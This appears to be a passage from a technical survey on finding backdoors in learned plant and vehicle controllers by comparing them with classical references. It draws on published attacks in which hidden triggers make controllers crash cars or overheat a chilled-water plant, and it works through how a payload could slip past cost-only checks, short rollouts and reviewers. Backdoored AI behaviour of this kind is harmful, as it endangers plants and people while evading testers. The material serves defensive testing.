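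Comparing a new controller with an older one makes the search harder, because it has to find states where one fails and the other does not. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes a search for simulated aircraft encounters that ended in a near collision with the collision-avoidance system ACAS X but not with TCAS, the older system it replaces. The researchers called this search extremely difficult, since both systems are very safe and ACAS X is safer overall. The cases it found were all operationally rare, such as aircraft that turned while climbing or descending fast. These were ordinary weaknesses, however, and two aircraft can come gradually closer to a collision, whereas a backdoor with a sharp trigger gives no such warning.

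Some searches save simulation time by predicting which tests will fail. Biagiola and Tonella trained a classifier on the failures a learned controller made during its training, and simulated only the conditions the classifier rated most dangerous. They found 50% more failures than an earlier sampling method. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the classifier with a learned model that predicts a whole run step by step. In three simulated tasks, its best searches found 29%, 22% and 79% more new failures than the best alternatives.

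Both methods rely on the controller's training log, which would come from the supplier. An attacker could remove the episodes that contain the trigger. The model that Xu and colleagues trained also predicts the controller's actions, and the controller is queried only when a promising test goes to the simulator. If the log contains no examples of the payload, the predicted runs are unlikely to contain it either, so the search would not favor the conditions that trigger it.

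### Steering the plant to chosen states

Testers cannot freely choose the starting state in some simulators or in any real plant. In *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023) developed a way to build a simplified model that can be used to steer a simulated system towards a chosen group of states. They recorded 2,500 runs per task, reduced the measurements to a few important quantities and grouped similar states into clusters. An algorithm then learned how likely each action was to lead from one cluster to another. For a simulated lunar lander, this method turned about 560,000 recorded steps into a model with about 1,100 states.

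In *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning*, Muškardin (2024) describes how the team used these models to compare two learned controllers. They used the model to steer the system to a chosen cluster, then let one of the controllers take over. They repeated this up to 8,000 times per cluster, alternating the controllers, and used a statistical test to see whether one failed more often. The comparison matters because some starting states may be impossible for any controller to survive. Anand, Mehta and colleagues, in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, also separate a controller's own errors from unsolvable tasks.

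The two lunar-lander controllers had almost the same average score, 280 and 283, but their failure rates differed significantly in eight of the ten clusters tested. The controller with the higher average failed more often in all eight. Two controllers that balanced a pole on a cart both had perfect scores, but differed significantly in six of ten clusters. Controllers with similarly good averages can therefore differ greatly in particular clusters, even without a backdoor.

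Muškardin notes that the method compares failure rates, whereas differential testing usually compares outputs for identical inputs. The method also works only with a limited list of possible actions, so a tester would have to divide the chilled-water set-point into steps. A plant owner could use only the steering part and query both controllers in each state along the way.

The clusters alone are too coarse to find the example trigger. The lunar-lander model used 1,024 clusters. If they divided the example plant's input space evenly, each would be about 120 times the size of the trigger region. Even in the right cluster, the tester would need to try about 370 different states for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger region. Testing every cluster this thoroughly brings the total back to about 374,000 states.

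The team therefore tested only the ten most important clusters, those where the choice of action most affected the expected reward. They estimated importance from one of the learned controllers under test. An attacker could train a controller to make the trigger region seem unimportant, so a backdoor test should estimate importance from the plant model instead. The clusters come from recorded runs, so a condition that never occurred in those runs may have no cluster of its own.

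### A challenger trained on the controller's own runs

Fuzzing falls between random sampling and following a slope. It makes small random changes to earlier test cases, keeps the interesting ones and changes those again. He et al. combined it with differential testing in Delta, the method behind the reward comparison described earlier. They had no trusted reference, so they trained a second controller, the *challenger*, on recorded runs of the controller under test.

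Delta has two phases. In the first, an existing fuzzing program spends two hours looking for starting conditions that make the controller fail, while Delta records every state, action and reward. An algorithm then trains the challenger from these records alone. In the second, also two hours long, Delta starts both controllers from the same state and reports an "optimality bug" whenever the challenger gets more total reward.

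Three scores decide which starting states to change next:

- **Diversity (D)** measures how unfamiliar the states in a run are. One neural network with fixed random weights gives an arbitrary output for each state, and a second network learns to predict that output. The second network's error is large in parts of the state space that the tests have not yet explored.
- **Regret (A)** is e raised to the power of the challenger's reward minus the tested controller's reward. It is 1 for a tie and about 148 when the challenger wins by five points.
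- **Inconsistency (I)** is the share of the regions visited by the tested controller that the challenger also visited. Despite its name, a low value means that the two behaved differently.

Delta combines them into

E = αD + βA + λ(1 − I)

where α, β and λ are weights, and picks starting states with probability proportional to E.

He and colleagues tested Delta on five standard simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot), and making a one-legged and a two-legged robot move forward (Hopper and Walker2D). They tried three training algorithms for the challenger. The best, BCQ, limits the challenger to actions similar to those in the records, and produced the roughly 2,500 reported bugs per task mentioned earlier. They also ran three fuzzing programs, which are designed to find crashes, with the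 same challenger for the same two hours. Delta found 50.2% more bugs on average than the best fuzzing program in each task.

| Task | Bugs found with Delta | Bugs found with the best alternative | Distinct starting regions found with Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 106 | 72 | 81 |
| MountainCar | 3,752 | 1,959 | 58 |
| Acrobot | 5,450 | 3,869 | 467 |
| Hopper | 1,739 | 1,261 | 1,649 |
| Walker2D | 1,543 | 1,150 | 1,508 |

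The bugs were less varied than the totals suggest. In MountainCar, the 3,752 bugs came from only 58 small regions of starting states and involved three or four patterns of behaviour. All three scores contributed to the results. Removing the regret score reduced the number of bugs found in Acrobot by 59%, and removing the diversity score halved the number of distinct regions in CartPole.

A challenger can expose bugs even if it performs worse overall. In Acrobot, its average reward was slightly lower than the tested controller's, yet it did better from thousands of starting states. At least some of the bugs were real weaknesses, because further training on the runs where the challenger did better improved the tested controller's average reward in all five tasks, by 12% in Walker2D. In the main experiments, He and colleagues assumed that the same starting state always leads to the same run.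 In a version of Hopper with random wind, they ran each controller five times per starting state and reported a bug only when the difference was statistically significant. Delta found 88 bugs in this test, compared with 32 for the best alternative.

He and colleagues did not test Delta on controllers with backdoors. The diversity score would probably not lead Delta into a narrow trigger region. Once the second network has learned to predict the states around the region, its error inside the region will also be low, even though no test has entered it. The trigger can affect regret and inconsistency only after a run has hit it.

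If a run does enter the region, the outcome depends on what the challenger has learned. Suppose the first phase recorded a million states spread evenly over the example plant's inputs. About eight would lie inside the trigger region, with the set-point at 12 °C, and about 56 in the narrow zone around it, with the set-point near 8 °C. A challenger that averaged over all the states in both groups would choose 8.5 °C. This is 3.5 °C below the backdoored controller's set-point and close to that of the clean controller, which the tester cannot obtain.

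Now suppose the fuzzing program found that the plant fails there and tried many similar states, so the records contain 5,000 from inside the region. The same average is then almost 12 °C, and the challenger copies the payload. Recording failures as bad examples may not prevent this. The tested controller always takes the same action in a given state, so the records contain no outcomes for 8 °C inside the region, and BCQ avoids actions that the records don't support. More thorough safety testing could therefore make the challenger less useful for finding the backdoor, although the failures would already be a warning.

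To reduce the copying, the tester can divide the input space into blocks and train a separate challenger for each one, leaving out that block's records and using the challenger only there. This is the same safeguard as for the fitted model of expected differences. Such a challenger is still a poor substitute for an independent reference, because it may learn any fault that extends beyond its block.

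Delta could also miss a backdoor if the reward counts only energy. A payload that warms the water might then score better than the challenger's sensible set-point, and Delta would report nothing. A tester who adapts the method should add a penalty for damp rooms to the reward and record every large difference between the two controllers' actions, regardless of which gets the higher reward.

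## Deciding which differences are explained

A random sample of 374,000 plant states should contain about three from the example trigger region. If the residuals follow a normal distribution, a threshold of three standard deviations will flag those three along with about 1,010 harmless states. The tester has to clear as many of the harmless ones as possible without clearing the three. The steps are:

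1. Discard states in which the reference controller is unreliable, and record them as untested.
2. Group neighbouring states that show the same kind of difference.
3. Check each group against reasons fixed before the test, such as an active limit, a forecast that the reference lacks, or a lower cost.
4. Pass on every group that no reason explains as a candidate region.

### Discarding and grouping

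The first step is quick because the tester has already listed the conditions in which the reference is unreliable. In some other states, the reference works as intended but no controller could prevent trouble. Anand and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that keeps failing to deliver packages. Its policy may be at fault, or someone may have left a pallet in its way. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, call a state safe if at least one policy could avoid harm from there, whatever happens next. They blame the tested policy only for harm that it could have avoided. If a building is already so damp that even the coldest water cannot dry it in time, the damp rooms are no evidence against the learned controller. The tester then has to judge the difference in actions without relying on the consequences.

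Grouping flagged states by ordinary distance works badly. The three trigger states have almost the same load, wet-bulb temperature and supply-air set-point, but their other three inputs can take any value, so each trigger state may be closer to dozens of harmless flagged states than to the other two.

The one-input-at-a-time sweeps described earlier work better, because they show how far each large difference extends along every input. States whose ranges overlap on every input belong in the same group. All three trigger states would produce roughly the same narrow ranges.

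The tester could also group states by what the plant does afterwards. He et al. did this with the runs their challenger had won, and the number of groups depended heavily on how similar two runs had to be to share a group. For the one-legged robot, the number fell from about 1,030 to 94 and then 57 as they loosened the cut-off. A loose cut-off saves work, but it could put trigger states in a group with harmless ones, and the tester might then clear them all together. The tester should therefore check several states from each group, including the one with the largest residual.

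### Reasons that can fail

A reason is useful only if it predicts something that the tester can check and that could turn out to be false.

Suppose someone claims that the learned controller is following a limit the reference does not include. For example, the operators may have banned water colder than 8 °C while they repair a pump. The tester adds this limit to the operator rule and queries it again. If the rule's output rises from 7 to 8 °C and the learned controller also chose 8 °C, the limit explains the difference. If the learned controller chose 12 °C, the limit explains one degree of the five-degree difference and leaves four unexplained.

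If a forecast might explain a difference, the tester changes the forecast and checks whether the difference disappears. A controller that saves cold water for an expensive afternoon should stop when the tester gives it a flat electricity price. The example controller receives no forecast, but it could have learned to use the time of day to predict when electricity becomes expensive. A pre-cooling strategy should therefore change when the tester moves the time from morning to late evening, while the payload would stay at 12 °C. The payload also changes the water temperature in the wrong direction for pre-cooling, which needs colder water.

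### Running both controllers from the same state

To check for a lower cost, the tester starts two rollouts from the flagged state, one under each controller. Both need the same measurements, stored values, weather and building load. At the end of a set horizon, the tester compares

ΔJ = J(learned) − J(reference)

where J is the cost of the energy used, and separately lists every limit that each run broke. The difference counts as explained if the learned controller's run cost less, or about the same within a margin set in advance, and stayed within all the limits.

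The example shows why the limits must be checked separately from cost. Suppose the chiller draws 300 kW when it makes water at 7 °C. At 12 °C it would draw about 15% less, which saves 135 kWh over three hours. Even if the pumps use an extra 60 kWh, the learned controller still saves 75 kWh overall, so a check based on cost alone would clear the payload.

The result also depends on how long the rollout runs. With the room response assumed earlier, water that is 5 °C too warm eventually warms the rooms by 2.5 °C, and 63% of that change happens in the first hour. If the limit allows a rise of 1.5 °C, the rooms exceed it after about 55 minutes. A half-hour rollout would show a rise of only 1 °C, so the payload would pass the test.

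A longer rollout may not help, because the load could leave the trigger's narrow band after a single five-minute step and the learned controller would then behave normally again. The rooms would warm by about 0.2 °C, energy use would fall slightly, and the payload would pass the check again. But the real plant could stay in the trigger region for hours on a steady day, or if an attacker falsified the readings. The tester should therefore run a second pair of rollouts with the load, weather and operators' set-points fixed. A few sound strategies will fail this stricter check because they depend on conditions changing, so a person will have to review them.

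### Ranking disagreements by their outcomes

Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, developed DISAGREEMENTS, an algorithm that shows people how two learned controllers differ. One controller, the Leader, runs in a simulator. At every step, the algorithm queries the other controller, the Disagreer, for its action. When the two actions differ, the Disagreer takes over for five steps in a video game or ten in a driving simulation. The algorithm saves this branch, returns the simulator to the state where the two disagreed, and lets the Leader continue. After ten runs, the controllers swap roles, because the Leader determines which states come up.

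This produces far more disagreements than anyone can watch, so the algorithm ranks them by

importance = |V(last state of the Leader's branch) − V(last state of the Disagreer's branch)|

Here V is the sum of the two controllers' estimates of how good a state is, each scaled from 0 to 1. Amitai and Amir use the last state because many disagreements have no lasting effect. For example, two cars might overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. A filter removes clips that overlap too much, and the five highest-ranked disagreements that remain are shown as short videos.

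In the first user study, 74 people watched clips of controllers playing the game Frogger and judged which of two was better. Some saw clips chosen by DISAGREEMENTS, and others saw clips chosen by an older method, HIGHLIGHTS, which picks important moments for each controller separately. The DISAGREEMENTS group was right significantly more often for all three pairs of controllers. In the second study, 45 people tried to work out what driving controllers cared about, such as speed or distance from other cars. DISAGREEMENTS was significantly better for only one of two pairs, and mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips for that pair happened to be misleading. People were no more confident with one method than with the other.

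These studies support showing reviewers both controllers' runs from the same state. However, the participants were choosing between ordinary controllers without backdoors. Ten runs would also be very unlikely to reach the example trigger, so a tester should start the branches from states that sampling has already flagged. Ranking only by the last state could miss a brief but serious event, such as a humidity spike that is over before the branch ends, so the ranking should also consider the worst moment in each branch.

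The ranking also depends on the controllers' own estimates, which is a serious weakness when one of them is under suspicion. The test for preferences that Gajcin and colleagues used has the same weakness. They suggest treating two ratings as similar if they differ by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a backdoored network gave damp rooms a normal rating, the test could classify its payload as a harmless preference. As with the paired rollouts, the ratings should come from the plant model.

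### Regret

*Regret* is the extra cost of using one controller when another would have done better. In a paired rollout, the alternative is the reference controller. Bellis, Denil and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for the Competitive Analysis of Model Predictive Controllers*, use a stricter version that covers a whole set of alternatives:

Reg(U) = highest cost under controller U − lowest cost under any alternative in the set

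They proved that no algorithm can decide in general whether this regret exceeds a given value, so they looked for an approximation. They trained a neural network to imitate a model-predictive controller, then used a verification tool to bound what could happen with the network in control. When the tool found a poorly performing run that the original controller would not have produced, they added data from that run and trained a new network.

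They tried this on a pendulum mounted on a cart and on a bicycle following a path. Twenty rounds took more than 90 minutes for each problem, and no network passed, possibly because the bounds were too loose. But early experiments on the pendulum revealed that the model-predictive controller was minimising a cost that its developers had not intended. A tester who finds that the learned controller achieves a lower cost than the reference should therefore check the reference's cost function as well.

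Other work compares model-predictive control with the best plan in hindsight, which someone could have made knowing all the disturbances in advance. For linear plants with accurate predictions, *The Power of Predictions in Online Control* (2020) proves that the expected regret grows at most in proportion to

λ²ᵏT + 1

where k is the number of steps the controller looks ahead, T is the length of the run and λ is a number below 1 that depends on the plant. If λ is 0.9, looking ahead 20 steps instead of 10 cuts the first term by 88%. *Bounded-Regret MPC via Perturbation Analysis* (2022) covers nonlinear plants with limits and imperfect predictions. Its bound requires a long enough horizon and small enough errors, and it gets worse as the errors grow.

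Planning further ahead doesn't always help. In simulations with large prediction errors, *Empirical Study of Dynamic Regret in Online Model Predictive Control* (2025) found the lowest regret with a horizon of 20 steps. Regret fluctuated and rose as the horizon grew from 30 to 100. A classical reference controller with poor forecasts could therefore perform worse than a sound learned controller because the reference plans too far ahead.

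A plant owner is unlikely to know the constants in these bounds, but the tester can calculate the best plan in hindsight. Suppose the model-predictive controller uses 6,000 kWh in a simulated day, and the best plan with full knowledge of the day's load and weather uses 5,900 kWh. No controller can save more than 100 kWh in that model without breaking a limit. If the learned controller appears to save 400 kWh, either it broke a limit or something is wrong with the simulation or the solver. The tester should find out which before accepting the saving as an explanation.

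### When a better alternative proves a fault

*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) defines a bug as a state from which some other policy would do better than the one under test. It is usually impossible to calculate the best possible result, but one better run is enough to prove that a bug exists. If the learned controller uses 460 kWh from some state and the reference uses 400 kWh within the same limits, the learned controller uses at least 60 kWh more than the best policy would.

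Much less follows when the learned controller does better than the reference. If the learned controller uses 380 kWh and the reference uses 400 kWh, the best policy might still use only 300 kWh, because the reference may be a poor controller. This is another reason to require that the learned controller's run stays within the limits, not just that it breaks fewer of them than the reference's run.

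A bug in this sense is also not always where the harm begins. In an example from Jain and colleagues, a car accelerates towards a wall. Every earlier state in that run counts as a bug, including one 27 steps before, when the car turned a corner. They therefore look for the *fault*, the decision that takes the policy from a state where it could still avoid harm to one where it might not.

The tester can look for the harmful decision by running the learned controller but using the reference controller's action whenever the plant is in the suspicious group of states. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) makes similar replacements, using a default action or a default policy, to see which of a controller's decisions matter. If the rooms stay dry with the replacement and become damp without it, the learned controller's actions in that group caused the problem. If they become damp either way, the cause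 is probably elsewhere.

Some faults can be found without a reference controller. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) compare a state with an easier version of it. They run the same policy several times from each state, pair the runs, and report a bug if the run from the easier state scores lower in every pair. In the example plant, a load of 80% should be easier to handle than 83%. With the other inputs at their trigger values, the backdoored controller keeps the rooms dry at 83% but lets them become damp at 80%. If the policy did equally well from both states, the easier state would score lower in all of five pairs about 3% of the time, and in all of ten pairs about 0.1% of the time.

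This check could cover some of the conditions in which the reference is unreliable, but it also finds many ordinary weaknesses. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a testing tool, reports more than 100 such bugs in a single controller that balanced a pole on a cart. In each, the controller could balance a pole that started at a lean but failed when the pole started closer to upright.

### How a payload can pass the checks

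Rollouts in the supplier's simulator cannot show that a difference is harmless, because a malicious simulator can corrupt them just as it can corrupt a model-predictive reference. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* shows that a backdoor planted through a malicious simulator can still work on a real robot. The tester should instead use the owner's separately fitted plant model, after checking that it reproduces some logged days. Running the supplier's simulator as well can still be useful, because any disagreement between the two gives the tester something specific to investigate. For example, 12 °C water might leave the rooms dry in the supplier's simulator but damp in the owner's model.

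Harm can also occur after the rollout ends. Suppose a payload empties a cold-water tank at noon, five hours before electricity becomes expensive. A two-hour rollout shows a saving, because the tank has supplied some of the cooling in place of the chiller. The tester can extend the run to a full day, or add the cost of refilling the tank at the later price. A payload that keeps switching a chiller on and off could wear it out over months while barely affecting the energy bill. No practical rollout would last until the breakdown, but a limit on starts per hour would catch the frequent switching.

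Reviewers can also be a weakness, because they can invent a reason for almost any difference. They could explain the payload as "saving energy", "responding to a bad sensor" or "preparing for lower load". Amitai and Amir saw something similar when some participants who watched HIGHLIGHTS clips thought the best Frogger player was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed the frog leaping back and forth between logs.

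To find out how easily reviewers accept bad explanations, the tester can mix decoys with the real cases. The tester makes the decoys by taking 20 ordinary states and replacing the learned controller's action in each with one that rollouts show to be harmful, and doesn't tell the reviewers which cases are decoys. If the reviewers find a reason for ten of the decoys, their explanations for the real cases deserve little trust. A reason that a reviewer thinks of during the review may still be right, but the tester should write it down as a new prediction and test it on states that the reviewer hasn't seen.

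### Counting the false alarms

The table shows what happens to the 374,000 sampled states at each step of the procedure, assuming that the reference is reliable in all of them. The raw threshold flags 5% of states, so it is stricter than the 1.5 °C limit used earlier, which flagged 2%. The cost check clears 95% of the harmless states that reach it.

| Stage | Harmless states left | Trigger states left | Trigger states as a share of the total |
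|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 374,000 | 3 | 0.0008% |
| Raw divergence threshold | 18,700 | 3 | 0.02% |
| Residual threshold of 3 standard deviations | 1,010 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Cost check | 50 | 3 | 6% |

At ten minutes per state, people could examine the remaining 53 states in about nine hours, but they would need more than 3,000 hours to examine all 18,700 states above the raw threshold. The residual threshold also saves computing time. If each rollout takes two seconds, running both controllers from about 1,010 states takes a little over an hour, compared with 21 hours for 18,700 states.

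The final share of 6% depends on two favourable assumptions, one of which is that the residuals follow a normal distribution. With the heavy-tailed distribution described earlier, about 5,160 harmless states would exceed the threshold and 258 would remain after the cost check. The trigger states would then make up only about 1% of the states left to review, and the review would take more than 40 hours.

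The other assumption is that the cost check clears 95% of harmless states. If it cleared only 80%, about 200 harmless states would remain and the share would fall to 1.5%. He and colleagues' challenger beat a well-trained controller in thousands of cases, which suggests that sound controllers often lose such comparisons. The tester can estimate the real rate by running the same check on a controller from a trusted source.

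The table also assumes that all three trigger states stay flagged. They come from the same region and lead to similar rollouts, so an error that clears one will probably clear all three. Examining more samples from the region would not protect against a bad plant model. A sample of this size also has about a 15% chance of containing exactly one trigger state, so the tester can't dismiss a flagged state just because it has no flagged neighbours.

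### Telling a trigger from a harmless oddity

At this stage the tester can afford thousands of extra queries for each remaining group. The most useful ones find out which inputs matter, how sharp the edges are and what the controller does inside. Different causes tend to leave different patterns:

| Cause | Inputs that matter | Edges | Action inside the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-cooling | Time of day, load, weather | Usually gradual, or at a change in the electricity price | Changes with load and weather |
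| A second chiller starting | Mostly load | Sharp, but usually on one side only | Changes smoothly with load |
| Poor training | Often many | Irregular | Often erratic |
| The example backdoor | Three, with no physical reason for the combination | Sharp on both sides of each band | Always close to 12 °C |

The sweeps used for grouping already give most of this information. In the example, the set-point jumps from about 8 to 12 °C and back as the load passes through its band. Physical strategies rarely work like that, because if warm water is sensible at 80% load, it should usually be sensible at 78% or 82% too. A sound controller would also probably respond to at least one of the three inputs that do not affect the payload.

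*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) maps such regions exactly for controllers with discrete inputs and actions. The program starts from one state and checks every state that is one small step away. It adds a state to the region if the action is the same, then checks that state's neighbours in turn, and it records states where the action differs as the boundary. The boundary states closest to the start show the smallest changes that would alter the decision. The program needs only the controller's outputs, so the supplier doesn't have to provide the network's weights.

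A tester could apply this to the example plant by dividing each input into steps of 0.005 and treating set-points within 0.5 °C of each other as the same action. If the tester searched all six inputs, the region would contain about a billion states, because the three irrelevant inputs have 201 levels each. If the tester first finds these three by varying one input at a time and then holds them fixed, the region shrinks to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 states, with another 150 just outside its faces. Mapping it then takes 275 queries.

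A small region can be legitimate. Elashkin and Grumberg examined a simulated taxi that had to collect a passenger. In one state, the fully trained controller's decision to pick up the passenger held across a region of only three states, because a pickup is correct only when the taxi and the passenger are in the same place. A decision to drive south held across 125 states. In the pickup state, an untrained controller made a wrong move that held across nine states. In a separate navigation task, a trained controller moved forward for no clear reason in a region of just two states. The tester therefore has to check whether something about the plant explains a narrow region.

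Once the tester has estimated the edges of the box, they can check the estimate by querying random states inside it. If 100 such states all produce about 12 °C, the tester can be 95% confident that at least 97% of the box does too. Paired rollouts from several of these states then show whether the harm occurs throughout the box or depends on something else, such as how damp the rooms already are.

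None of these patterns is conclusive. Poor training can produce a sharp, narrow region by accident, and an attacker who expects this test could give a trigger gradual edges or choose inputs that seem physically related. The tester can use a region's shape to decide what to investigate first, but a group should stay on the list of candidate regions until a specific explanation for the difference has passed its check.

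## Which known backdoors the comparison would reveal

No published study appears to have run this test in full. A direct trial would take continuous controllers with known backdoors, compare each with a PID loop, a model-predictive controller or an operator rule, and count how many backdoors the comparison revealed. Luo and colleagues compared a learned controller with a rule on working plants, but nobody had planted a backdoor in the learned controller. Researchers who study backdoors usually compare a suspect controller with clean runs of a neural network, or search it for backdoors without comparing it with anything.

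Papers on known backdoors are useful because they describe the triggers, the payloads and how well the backdoored controllers perform in normal use. Some also give the action that a clean controller takes in the same state. We can only infer from these figures whether comparison with a classical controller would have exposed the payload.

### A traffic controller with ordinary-looking triggers

The backdoored vehicle controllers of Wang and colleagues are the most similar to the example plant. Their simulated track is a 230-metre circle with 21 vehicles. Human drivers on this track soon produce stop-and-go waves, in which each driver brakes a little harder than the one ahead. One car with a learned controller smooths the waves in about 50 seconds. On a single lane, the controller sets the car's acceleration based on the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

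One backdoor makes the car brake for no reason, which restarts the waves. Another makes it accelerate into the car ahead, whose driver can then make an insurance claim. The table shows what the clean and backdoored controllers did in the same trigger states, including a crash on a two-lane version of the track.

| Backdoor | Own speed | Speed of car ahead | Gap | Clean controller's acceleration | Backdoored controller's acceleration |
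|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congestion | 3.99 m/s | 3.64 m/s | 13.45 m | 0.18 m/s² | −2.1 m/s² |
| Crash, one lane | 3.99 m/s | 2.23 m/s | 2.17 m | −2.98 m/s² | 0.78 m/s² |
| Crash, two lanes | 3.80 m/s | 1.81 m/s | 2.08 m | −0.98 m/s² | 0.09 m/s² |

Classical controllers exist for this task too. Wang and colleagues cite a field experiment in which a single car removed the waves with a simple model-based controller. Basic physics gives a good idea of what such a reference would do in these states. If the car ahead holds its speed, the car behind avoids a collision only by braking at a rate of at least

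(own speed − speed of car ahead)² / (2 × gap)

In the single-lane crash state, any reference that avoids the crash must brake at 1.76² / (2 × 2.17), or about 0.71 m/s², or harder. The backdoored controller instead accelerates at 0.78 m/s², so the two commands have opposite signs and differ by at least about 1.5 m/s². A rollout of the backdoored controller would show the cars colliding after about one second.

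In the congestion state, the formula gives only 0.005 m/s², so the car has no need to brake. A controller designed to smooth traffic would roughly hold its speed, so the backdoored controller would differ from it by about 2 m/s². An alarm based only on the controller's output would not help, because the clean controller brakes even harder when a crash is near. The rollout would also need to include the other cars and run for at least 25 seconds, because the waves took that long to return. Five seconds after braking, the backdoored controller accelerated at 0.59 m/s² with 13 metres of free road ahead. A sound controller might do about the same, so a tester who sampled only that moment could miss the backdoor.

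The two-lane crash is harder to detect. The car needs to brake at 0.95 m/s² to avoid it, and the clean controller brakes only slightly harder than that. The backdoored controller almost coasts, so their accelerations differ by only about 1 m/s². The clean controller also smooths traffic in both lanes by changing lanes rapidly, which Wang and colleagues say a simple model-based controller cannot do. The tester would have to ignore the lane changes when comparing actions, but keep them in the rollout in case one prevents the crash.

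These triggers also seem fairly easy to hit. The congestion backdoor's trigger samples centre on speeds of 3.94 and 3.35 m/s and a gap of 12.31 m. Suppose the trigger region is a box with that centre, and the state in the table that set off the backdoor is at one corner. If the tester draws both speeds uniformly from 0 to 5 m/s and the gap from 0 to 20 m, about one state in 3,800 falls inside the box. About 11,000 draws then give a 95% chance of a hit, compared with 374,000 in the example plant.

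Other checks would probably have missed these backdoors. The backdoored controller's average total reward was 468.2, against 469.2 for the clean one. The triggers were also well inside the normal data. By covariance-weighted distance, 99% of the clean samples lay within 27.0 of the centre, and the congestion and single-lane crash triggers lay at 15.5 and 8.8. Wang and colleagues tried two defences that look for unusual patterns in a network's internal activity. Neither could separate 800 trigger samples from 80,000 clean ones, even with trigger samples that a real defender would not have. Comparing actions has a better chance of revealing the backdoors because it doesn't require the inputs or the network's internal activity to look unusual.

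### Triggers outside normal operation

The backdoors in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* have triggers that never occur in normal operation. In three simulated robot tasks, the trigger is an extra input that is normally off. When it is on, the payload sets every motor command to −1, the lowest value, and the robot falls over or stops moving. In 92% to 98.5% of states with the trigger on, the controllers' motor commands were all within 0.2 of −1.

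Without the trigger, the backdoored controllers performed close to normally. The one-legged robot's average score was 11% higher than that of a controller without a backdoor, and the two-legged runner's was 6% lower. Both differences are about as large as the ordinary variation in the scores, so an owner could not have identified the backdoored controllers from these results.

A tester with a complete list of the network's inputs could find this trigger in minutes by switching on the extra input. The payload's commands would then usually differ greatly from those of a sensible reference controller, and a rollout would show the robot falling. But a tester who samples only normal operating states would never find the trigger, however large the sample.

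The real robots are a harder case because their trigger is something a depth camera sees. One robot had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot. With the trigger in view, it accelerated, hardly turned and crashed. A second robot had to deliver a ball to a table, but turned sharply left and dropped it. A classical planner that knew where the obstacles were would have braked or steered away, so the divergence would have been obvious once the trigger appeared.

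The tester is unlikely to make the trigger object appear. A camera image contains thousands of values, and random sampling would practically never produce a particular object. The tester could place objects in front of the camera, but would have to guess the right one. The example plant has only six numerical inputs, so the problem is much smaller. An out-of-range trigger there would have to be a false reading, such as a wet-bulb temperature far above any the site has recorded.

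*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 backdoors of roughly this kind on 11 simulated tasks. The single-backdoor versions set one input to a fixed value, often an extreme one. For example, in a task where a cart balances a pole, one trigger is a cart speed of 100, which never occurs in normal play. In a task where a motor swings up a pendulum, one trigger is a rotation speed of 8, the highest the simulator allows. The payload is often the maximum torque in one direction.

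A tester can look for such triggers by changing one input at a time. Suppose the tester takes 50 ordinary states from the example plant and tries 200 values of each input, from well below its normal range to well above it. This takes 60,000 comparisons, and a computer can run the operator rule for all of them in less than a second. Such a payload would show up as a set-point that jumps to the same value in all 50 states.

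The reference becomes less reliable at such extremes. A PID loop that receives an absurd speed reading will also command its maximum output, and may push in the same direction as the payload. The tester can reduce this problem by giving the reference the nearest value within the input's normal range. A clean neural network may also behave strangely when an input is far outside its training data, so a large divergence there is weak evidence of a planted backdoor. The owner should still know that one faulty sensor could cause such a divergence.

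Some of these backdoors also reduce normal performance noticeably. Ma and colleagues measure clean performance on a scale where 1 is full performance. With one backdoor per controller, clean performance averaged 0.94 across all tasks, and the payload appeared in 85% of trigger states. For a robot arm the figures were 0.99 and 98.5%, but for a one-legged robot they were only 0.82 and 85%. An owner who knew what to expect from the one-legged robot might notice the loss without any comparison. When the trigger stayed on, the pendulum's score fell from −160 to as low as −1,370, about the same as with random actions.

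### Signs of a backdoor without its trigger

The comparison would be much more powerful if a backdoor also changed the controller's behaviour outside the trigger region. Yu and colleagues report some evidence that this happens. They studied game-playing controllers that give a probability to each possible action, and measured how far those probabilities were from normal:

BDS = ½ × Σ [(pₖ − μₖ) / σₖ]²

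Here *pₖ* is the probability of action *k* at one moment, and *μₖ* and *σₖ* are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. BDS stands for behavioural drift score, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. With four actions, the score is 2 if each probability is one standard deviation from its mean, and 8 if one probability is four standard deviations away and the others are at their means.

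In the video game Breakout, clean controllers' scores clustered tightly, while backdoored controllers' scores were more spread out and had more extreme values. In a simulated sumo match, the backdoored controllers had the narrower spread. Yu and colleagues suggest that backdoored controllers have to bias their ordinary behaviour so that the payload activates reliably. A tester who relied on spread would have to watch for unusually narrow as well as unusually wide spreads.

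The evidence for changes without the trigger comes mainly from the plotted scores. The method's detection results are good, with an area under the curve above 0.90 in four video games, meaning that a randomly chosen backdoored run scores higher than a randomly chosen clean run more than 90% of the time. But that experiment tested whether the method could identify trigger activations, and Yu and colleagues elsewhere describe the backdoored controller as indistinguishable from a clean one on ordinary inputs.

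Most of the experiments also used a fixed list of actions, whereas a chilled-water controller chooses a temperature from a continuous range. The competitive games did have continuous actions, but Yu and colleagues leave extending their correction method to such controllers for future work. After five abnormal scores in a row, the method sometimes replaces the controller's action with one recorded in clean runs. In Breakout, this raised the average score under attack from 33 to 518, compared with 445 for the original controller without an attack.

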